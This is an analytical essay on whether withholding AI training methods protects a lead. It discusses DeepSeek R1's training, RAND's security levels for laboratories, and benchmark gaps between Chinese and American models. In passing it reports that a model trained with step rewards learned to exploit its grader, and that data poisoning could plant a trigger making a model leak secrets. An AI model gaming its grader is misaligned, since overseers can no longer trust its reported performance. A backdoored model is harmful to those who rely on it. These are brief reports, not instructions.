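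*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in revised form in *Nature* that September, first describes a simpler model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers took the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result and programs that must pass a set of tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format, but the researchers did not grade the reasoning itself.

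The training software then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group of 16:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Leaving aside the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its A is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal.

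DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization. Its researchers had described the method in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1. The method simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017, which needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary, which saves a good deal of memory but is probably not the reason R1 works. In DeepSeek's own test on a smaller model, the older algorithm did nearly as well once the researchers had tuned it carefully.

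Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempted answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work without examples written to teach this. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand cleaned-up examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. This made the model much more pleasant to use but added only two points on AIME. At the same $2 an hour, R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000 on top of V3, or about 5% of the figure for V3.

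### What OpenAI's announcement gave away

OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, but it announced that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It also published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem, and it included a handful of complete reasoning traces as examples. An experienced team could learn from this roughly what kind of training to try, that more compute would keep helping, and what the result should look like.

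The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that the most important information about atomic explosives was that they exist. In his view, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is about halfway to it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. It also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite little public information about how it worked.

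Knowing that something works saves a laboratory time mostly because it can stop pursuing the alternatives. Suppose a laboratory sees five promising directions, but only one will succeed, and that one would take the whole staff four months. The laboratory would need twenty months if it divided its staff equally among the five, but only four if a competitor's announcement identified the right one. These numbers are invented, and real research rarely divides so neatly, but the example shows how an announcement with no technical details can save a lot of time.

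OpenAI's announcement did not reveal which version of the idea worked, and DeepSeek tried at least two approaches that failed. Its researchers tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which OpenAI had supported in a well-known 2023 paper. They found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They also tried searching through many possible continuations, as the Go program AlphaGo does. But text has vastly more continuations than a board game, and they could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

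Moonshot arrived at much the same method. Its Kimi k1.5 model uses neither tree search nor rewards for individual steps, according to *Kimi's k1.5 is o1's newest competitor*. Moonshot's report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), says that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. If OpenAI had published its method, DeepSeek and Moonshot could presumably have skipped some of their experiments.

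If OpenAI had published its complete recipe with the September announcement, DeepSeek would have saved at most 130 days, and probably a good deal less. R1 needed V3's base model, which DeepSeek trained in November and December, according to Amodei's essay as quoted by BGR. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 then took about 278 hours, or less than twelve days. So even with the recipe, DeepSeek could hardly have released R1 at that size before late December. It might have built a smaller model sooner or finished V3 faster. Still, withholding the method seems to have delayed DeepSeek by weeks rather than many months.

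OpenAI's silence before it announced o1 may have protected its lead for longer. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had an internal project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems and which some employees considered a breakthrough. If Q* was an early form of the method behind o1, which OpenAI has not confirmed, then about fourteen months passed between that report and R1, and for nearly ten of them OpenAI had shown nothing of it. Hiding a success probably protects a lead better than hiding the method does, but a company can't hide the success once it wants to sell the result.

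### Why different teams find the same things

Simultaneous discovery is common in science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern. In his view, many discoveries seem to belong to one person only because others stopped work once they learned someone had beaten them.

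Such lists may exaggerate how alike the discoveries were. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied the dozen or so people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and concluded that they had not all found the same thing. The same might be true of o1 and R1. They behave similarly, but outsiders don't know how closely their training matches. Any difference matters less to a rival state than to a historian, because the state only needs a method that works about as well.

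AI companies are especially likely to duplicate one another's work because they read the same papers, mostly use chips from the same manufacturer, and tend to run into the same problem next. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the path from DeepSeek's earlier research to R1, including the failed attempts. DeepSeek's previous reinforcement learning had relied on worked examples that were slow to collect, so the obvious next question was whether a model could learn to reason without them. Others were asking similar questions. In November 2024, two months before R1, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published a training method that also used rewards for checkable answers.

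Some duplication is simply a matter of numbers. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to blindfolded people picking apples from a tree, who will reach for the same apple fairly often by chance alone. Suppose that, within a given period, an average of m teams would each find any particular insight, and that they work independently. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution. Among insights that at least one team finds, the share that two or more teams find is:

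1 − m e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))

If m, the average number of teams that find an insight, is 3, about 84% of the insights that anyone finds have more than one finder. The share is 42% if m is 1, and only 10% if m is 0.2. These figures assume that teams work independently, but teams follow the same trends, which makes duplication of popular ideas even more likely. An insight has a good chance of staying with one company only if few other teams can look for it or think to.

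### Methods that are harder to rediscover

Few teams can look for an insight that takes enormous experiments to find. DeepSeek's work on reasoning is a mild example. It first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on AIME. The gains appeared when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A team that could afford only the smaller models might well have decided that the approach didn't work. The threshold in this case was low, and Alibaba had already published a suitable 32-billion-parameter model that anyone could use. Almost nobody could discover a method that shows its value only in a billion-dollar training run.

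By contrast, DeepSeek could test its 8-bit arithmetic with little compute. It trained the larger of its two trial models on roughly a trillion tokens. That model was about the size of V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, so training it took about 6 × 21 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, around 4% of what V3 took. If DeepSeek had needed to test the technique at full size, each failure would have used as much compute as training V3.

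Epoch AI says that most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to do their own research. Epoch AI doubts that copying other companies' innovations can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because the companies with more compute can copy too. This gives defenders of secrecy a better argument than R1 does, because withholding a method should protect a lead best when finding the method takes much more compute than using it.

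Secrecy is also more effective for methods that leave no outward sign. Anyone who used o1 could see that it was slow, that it was much better at mathematics, and that OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning. A better way of filtering web pages just makes the next model somewhat better, and rivals can't tell whether the improvement came from the data, a larger model or longer training. They may not realise there is anything to look for, so they lack the advantage of knowing that someone has succeeded.

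A company reveals more if it also releases the model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. For instance, anyone who has the file can see that the model is a mixture of experts, but a rival couldn't easily tell from it how the training data was filtered.

R1 is a biased example. It became famous because a Chinese company matched a withheld method and everyone could see the resulting capability. If American companies have secret techniques that nobody else has found, there would be no similar case to cite. Known cases of rediscovery therefore probably overstate what independent research can do, and for a similar reason, known cases of theft probably understate what spies can do.

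### Methods that Chinese companies published in 2026

The account of R1 spread quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes R1's training as the de facto reference implementation for reasoning models. Chinese companies have kept publishing methods since, and their reports from early 2026 show how one company's research becomes available to the others.

In January, DeepSeek described a memory that lets a model look up common phrases in a table instead of recomputing them. In February, Zhipu released GLM-5, which uses a form of attention that DeepSeek had published the previous autumn. This method saves compute on long texts by letting the model refer back to only some earlier tokens. Moonshot described how it used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide a job among up to a hundred copies of itself working in parallel. American companies were by then also selling systems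 in which several agents share a task, but whether they trained them in a similar way is not public.

Zhipu also disclosed that GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The same arithmetic as before gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly twice V3's.

This openness makes independent rediscovery more dangerous to an American lead. If Chinese companies kept their methods from one another, each would have to find a withheld technique by itself. Because several of them publish, a technique that one company finds can reach the others, so the speed of the fastest company matters more than the average. But American developers can read the reports too, so a Chinese company that publishes a technique it found first lets competitors with far more compute use it.

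### How independent was DeepSeek?

DeepSeek built on published research. The transformer and the technique of prompting a model to write out its steps came from Google, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm descends from OpenAI's. DeepSeek also knew that o1 worked, because OpenAI had announced it. None of this counts against the critics of secrecy, since DeepSeek could use the research and the announcement without learning anything that OpenAI was withholding.

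A more serious doubt is whether R1 learned its reasoning from OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI's accusation of distillation implies. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the base version of V3 was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, but concedes that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of this training.

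The same paper gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3's knowledge, two months before o1 appeared. If that is accurate, the base model can't have picked up o1's reasoning from the web, although it could have picked up plenty of GPT-4's. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model, and R1-Zero did nearly as well as R1 on AIME, so any outside help with the later stages of R1's training would have mattered much less.

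DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released in August 2024. The ordinary version, tuned to follow instructions, solved 7.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 22.3%. On the 2025 competition, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba released the model, they solved 4.6% and 18.1%. Alibaba had finished the model before o1 came out, so o1's answers can't explain the gain.

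However, the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington found in 2025 that a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved substantially even when they gave rewards at random. Almost any reinforcement learning may bring out abilities that these models already have. The small model's 22.3% is also far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, so its success can't rule out that the large model had help.

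Most of this evidence comes from DeepSeek, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but there is independent evidence that the method works. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had used the same approach to teach a small model a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing time. Even if distillation from o1's outputs did contribute to R1, DeepSeek would also have guessed correctly how to train a reasoning model.

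R1 complicates the critics' claim that secrecy mainly holds back the public, because everyone could read how to train a reasoning model on the day DeepSeek released one. But the public learned only DeepSeek's method. OpenAI has never published how much compute o1 took or what data it used. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training o1 took ten times that, but it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

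## What it would take to keep training methods from a state

OpenAI's refusal to publish how it trained o1 is a communications policy. It takes almost no effort, and it keeps the method only from people who depend on what OpenAI publishes. An intelligence service has other sources, so keeping a method from it requires a security programme, with vetted staff, isolated computers and rules about who may discuss what with whom. A developer can easily adopt the policy without building the programme. OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in 2023, and in the same year a hacker read its employees' discussions on an internal forum.

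Developers must still keep a method out of public papers, since nobody can guard what is already published. But if a state obtains a method that a developer merely left out of its reports, that doesn't show that real security would have failed. Defenders of secrecy also can't claim that non-publication alone protects a method as well as a security programme could.

The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., July 2026) describes what it would take to keep training methods from a state. It adapts an earlier RAND framework for guarding model weights. The researchers consulted twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts judged how feasible each route of attack was for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work. The researchers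 compared the two sets of judgements to find where a proposed level of defence was too weak or too strict. They take no position on which methods deserve protection.

### What makes a method hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks. The first is size, because a person can carry a short idea in their head. The second is access, because everyone who needs the insight for their work could leak it. The third is the medium. The same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge, so a spy can copy a file, photograph a slide or ask somebody. The fourth is observability, or whether outsiders can detect the insight from the finished model, as they could with o1's long reasoning.

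Model weights are easier to guard in most of these respects. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights fill about 671 gigabytes, while a page of text describing a method takes about 3 kilobytes, roughly 200 million times less. A camera pointed at a whiteboard may therefore be all a spy needs to steal a method, but it is almost useless for stealing weights. From its second level upward, RAND's framework for securing weights also calls for keeping them on servers and off laptops, which removes many lines of attack. A company can't confine its training methods in the same way, because its researchers have to think and talk about them.

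### Forty-four routes and five classes of attacker

The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, eavesdropping, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Thirty-eight come from the earlier framework for weights. Of the six new ones, five involve people seeing, hearing or remembering things: former employees, leading questions in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model leaks secrets in response to some trigger.

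AI tools can also leak secrets without anyone attacking them. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole code base may suggest a restricted technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the file it came from.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes and matches each with a level of defence. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples of what the defence adds |
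|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, informal need-to-know sharing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months (an insider has less money but more access) | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
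| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Separately encrypted compartments, offline networks, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Shielded facilities, government-style clearances, no staff shared between the top compartments |

The most capable states can run operations of the fourth class more than 100 times a year. In one of the study's illustrations, a stolen training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so it would be well worth $10 million to a state to steal it. A developer that wants to keep its methods from China should therefore aim for at least level 4. The first two levels are ordinary good practice and mainly stop weaker attackers.

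RAND defines level 4 as a system that "can likely thwart" most routine state operations, but level 5, the highest, only as one that could "plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

### Why the experts worried most about people

The workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern. Encryption and passwords don't help when the person giving away the secret is entitled to know it. For example, a stranger at a conference can ask questions that sound like ordinary shop talk, and a researcher used to open discussion may answer without noticing that one of the details was confidential.

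A state can also pay, threaten or seduce people. It can train a candidate for job interviews and then wait for a laboratory to hire them. These operations take patience, but the experts thought that even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

Given this ranking, better software alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The ranking also explains why the higher levels are so intrusive, since a company can stop leaks through people only by restricting what those people do.

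### What levels 4 and 5 would do to a laboratory

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that few people know more than one or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's cost-saving training recipe depends on the data.

With no compartments, Chen asks on Slack, and a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a channel that logs every transfer and raises an alert about unusual ones. At level 4, two people must approve the request, Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked, and the computer restricts where Chen can send anything Chen writes using it. At level 5, Chen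 doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a storage device while two people supervise.

The security gain is large. By level 4, an attacker who controls every server on Chen's team can't read the other team's files, and a planted employee can reach only one compartment, so a state may have to mount a separate operation for each secret it wants.

But research suffers when people can't see each other's work. A summary answers the question Chen knew to ask. Reading the whole recipe might have led Chen to a better question, or to a change in the data that made half the recipe unnecessary. Level 4 also requires staff to follow strict rules on foreign travel, report relationships, and be searched when they leave secure areas. At level 5, nobody can work on the secrets remotely, and staff might have to live on site. A researcher who dislikes these rules can move to a laboratory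 with fewer of them, and may take the secrets along.

Whether the restrictions are worth the slowdown they cause depends on how the rival makes progress. If they slow a laboratory's research by 10%, it loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If the rival does its own research at an unchanged pace, the restrictions leave the laboratory further ahead only if theft would have moved that rival forward by more than 1.2 months a year. With a 30% slowdown, the threshold is 3.6 months. But the slowdown also holds back a rival that can only copy, because it can't copy what the laboratory hasn't yet discovered. The stronger China's own research is, the weaker the case for the restrictions, and DeepSeek's record suggests that China's research is strong.

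Some of these measures also take years to put in place. A company can't build shielded facilities, vet its staff and check its hardware suppliers in the month after it discovers something important, so it has to start before it knows whether it will have anything worth the effort.

### How far to trust the ratings

The RAND study is an organised collection of opinions. Nobody tested each security level by attacking a laboratory, or measured how much the restrictions slowed research. A defence that experts consider sufficient may fail in practice, and states have good reason to hide their best techniques from workshop participants.

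The sample is also small. The researchers collected yes-or-no judgements and converted the totals to a scale from 1 to 5. If half of twenty experts call an attack feasible, the true share among similar experts could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, or about 0.8 points either way on that scale. The appendix that was supposed to list the full scores contains none, so outsiders can't check how close the results were.

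The choice of experts may matter more than their number. Most specialised in security, and the table of participants lists only one under AI research and one under AI safety. Such a group is better placed to judge how a spy might get in than how much a laboratory loses when its teams stop talking to each other. The researchers report disagreement over these trade-offs. Traditional cybersecurity experts also doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, which those from intelligence mostly considered essential against states. Perhaps the intelligence veterans knew about attacks the others had never seen, or were used to employers for whom cost hardly mattered.

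The experts did agree about the lower levels and about the danger from insiders. Those conclusions are probably the safest to rely on.

### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic does not claim that it can stop a determined superpower. In the May 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it hopes that its models' weights are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It also doubts that isolated networks, which RAND includes in level 4, will be feasible within one to two years. Yet it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models that most need level 4 protection could arrive before that protection is ready.

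Since May 2025, the security standard that Anthropic applies to its most capable models has not covered sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. The only insiders it had previously excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard in force in May 2025 also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. These gaps include much of what RAND's experts feared most.

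Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level by itself. It had promised in its older policy to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires what Anthropic recommends, a company that does less is presumably not doing enough.

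A company might refuse to tighten security alone because China could still get the same methods from its competitors. Suppose that five American companies know equivalent methods, and that each has a 20% chance of losing them to China in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, the total falls only to 60%. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%. A company that adopts strict security by itself therefore slows its own research and barely changes what China learns. This is a good argument for common rules, though companies that don't want to pay for security also have an interest in making it.

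The recommendation has a second problem. Anthropic wants the industry to be able to stop even attackers backed by top-tier states, but RAND designed level 4 for those states' routine operations. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top-priority target.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also uses RAND's scale. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that could fully automate it. These levels are targets for the field, and they don't show what Google's defences can stop today. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires measures such as access controls and outside audits for highly capable models, but does not set a target on RAND's scale.

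These frameworks mainly cover weights, so a company could meet them and still let its training methods circulate freely among its staff. RAND's researchers explicitly allow for a company choosing level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to limit staff access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run), but it did not specify which attackers this should stop.

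A recent incident suggests how much ordinary weaknesses still matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used Anthropic models that their work didn't cover, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outsider, as Google did with Linwei Ding. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, which came in April 2026. Nobody took weights or breached the core networks, and the contractors had no reported connection to a state.

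### Should laboratories try to stop a superpower?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about the company's security, argued in a June 2024 essay for locking down AI laboratories. He believed that thousands of people at the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any vetting or separation between teams, although only dozens needed the key details of any given breakthrough. He thought having these secrets could be as valuable as having ten to a hundred times as much compute. He wanted vetted researchers working in secure rooms, isolated data centres and constant monitoring, and believed that only the government could provide enough protection against China.

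Aschenbrenner accepted that this would slow research. He argued that America would be better off with 90% of its research speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen. That is clearly right if the alternative is losing everything, but the comparison is much closer if a rival steals only some of the methods and finds many of the rest by itself. He also predicted that key breakthroughs toward human-level AI would leak from American laboratories to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended with no public evidence of such a leak. This counts against him only slightly, because a successful theft might well remain secret.

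His most interesting evidence comes from quantitative trading firms. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to destroy a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This shows that short, valuable ideas can be guarded. However, a trading firm mainly has to guard against other trading firms, which, unlike a state, can't tap its phones or threaten its employees' relatives.

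Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took nearly the opposite view in a 2025 strategy paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that security against a superpower is implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and would mean moving researchers to an isolated site and driving away the many who are Chinese nationals. They would instead try to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, with measures such as limited access to weights, insider-threat programmes and closed blinds during internal presentations.

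They also think that too much secrecy could be dangerous. They expect the great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to achieving it. A state that can't see into its rival's laboratories can't tell a threatening project from a harmless one, so it may assume the worst and attack. This argument depends on an untested theory of deterrence, and a state might also use what it sees to catch up. But if the theory is right, some successful espionage makes everyone safer, which complicates the national security case for secrecy.

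Their choice of target also weakens the case for withholding training methods in particular. A terrorist group might run stolen weights, but it could hardly afford to train a frontier model even if it knew the methods.

Both camps think the laboratories could not keep out a determined superpower at the time they wrote, and both want better basic security. They disagree about whether a lead over China is worth what it would take to defend it, which security experts cannot settle.

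Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid the choice by treating security as a matter of degree, with worthwhile gains at every level. This seems the most sensible of the three positions, even when the attacker is a state. A leading state can run a hundred routine operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a laboratory can defeat routine operations, the state has to decide whether that laboratory's methods matter more than, say, an enemy's war plans. It may well decide that they do, but it can't give top priority to every company and every method.

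### Why a rule from cryptography is a poor guide

Engineers often distrust secrecy about designs because of a rule that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. He wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Modern encryption follows this rule. Anyone can read how the Advanced Encryption Standard works, and public scrutiny has made people more confident in it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that depends on hiding its methods would seem to have bad security.

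The conclusion doesn't follow, because a training method is valuable in itself, while a cipher's design is only a means of protecting a message. An attacker who knows the design still has to find the key, and a 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A rival that learns a training method has no key to find. It still needs data, engineers and compute, but it can buy or build those, as DeepSeek did. A laboratory also can't take back a method that a rival has learned, whereas a user can replace a stolen key in seconds.

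Keeping the weights secret while publishing everything else protects against someone who wants that exact model, but not against a state that would accept an equally good model of its own.

Kerckhoffs's rule does apply to the laboratory's defences, which should hold even if an attacker knows how they work. His broader advice, to depend on as few secrets as possible, also applies. Each method that a company classifies means more people to vet and more transfers to log, and it slows down more research. A laboratory that tries to keep all its training details secret will probably guard most of them badly, but it has some chance of protecting the few methods that would save a rival many months if it concentrates on those.

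## How far behind rivals stay, and how much of that is due to secrecy

On most independent tests in 2026, the best new Chinese models were about as good as American models from four to eight months earlier. That lag would be evidence that withholding methods slows rivals if Chinese companies had the same chips, data and staff as the leading American companies. But they have far fewer chips, so secrecy may account for only a small part of the lag, or for none of it.

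### How testers turn scores into months

No single test covers everything a model can do, so testers combine many. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, does it with a set of its own. Both borrow from item response theory, a method that school examiners use to estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

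p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The lag is roughly the time since American models first reached the Chinese model's ability.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, on a level with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

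Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. For 2026, it compared open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months, or eight points on the index.

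Epoch AI also estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year. At that rate, the eight-point gap would represent nearly seven months of progress rather than four. The gap in months is shorter because American models improved faster than usual over the winter, from about 150 points in mid-November 2025 to 159 in late April. Four months is therefore a fair measure of the time between releases, but it makes the gap in capability look smaller than it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the gap is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

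Artificial Analysis, a company that rates commercial models, uses a simpler method: a weighted average of nine evaluations, from customer service at a bank to graduate-level science. Its page *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives Zhipu's August model a score of 60. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), that was level with Moonshot's Kimi K3. When Kimi K3 came out in July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it.

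The independent blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates Kimi K3's lag at under two months on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months on Epoch AI's. The Epoch AI estimate uses the few scores available within days of the release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests of two Chinese models by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which covered only cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both cybersecurity and overall ability.

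| Chinese model | Who measured, and what | American models at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK AISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
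| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro, February to March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, May to June 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

These are lags at the time of release, and American companies have released stronger models since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

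### Why the true lag is probably longer

The shortest estimates tend to come from tests that the developers picked or could prepare for. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and estimated a lag of eight months.

The pattern is clearest in CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. On a well-known set of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The gap is smaller on the science questions partly because they have become too easy to separate good models, and partly because developers train towards public tests.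 In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert writes that many companies buy data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do this too, but a company that trails on more tests has more to gain from it.

Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, 24 of them tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the model led a ranking for building web pages but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which some American models came close to 90%.

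News stories often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look even smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which gave the best American model a 2.7% lead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. These percentages measure differences in score, not time, and near the top of a scale a small difference can matter a lot. If one model gets 97% of questions right and another gets 94%, the second makes twice as many mistakes. So Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was premature, although Kimi K3 did lead some rankings.

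CAISI's figures also deserve some suspicion because CAISI is part of a government that restricts chip sales to China and would like those restrictions to work. It did reproduce DeepSeek's own result on one benchmark to make sure it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so it compared GLM-5.2 with something better than ordinary customers get.

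Unreleased models lengthen the lag further. Outsiders usually see only release dates, not when each developer reached a given capability. If an American company holds its model back for a months and a Chinese company holds its own back for c months, then:

true lag = lag between releases + a − c

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public first got a model of the same class on 9 June, fifteen weeks later. If a Chinese company typically releases a model a month after its staff first have it, the true lag at that point was about two and a half months longer than the gap between release dates. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows their actual delay, and it may be longer than a month. But American companies seem to test more before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month by itself.

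### Chips and experiments

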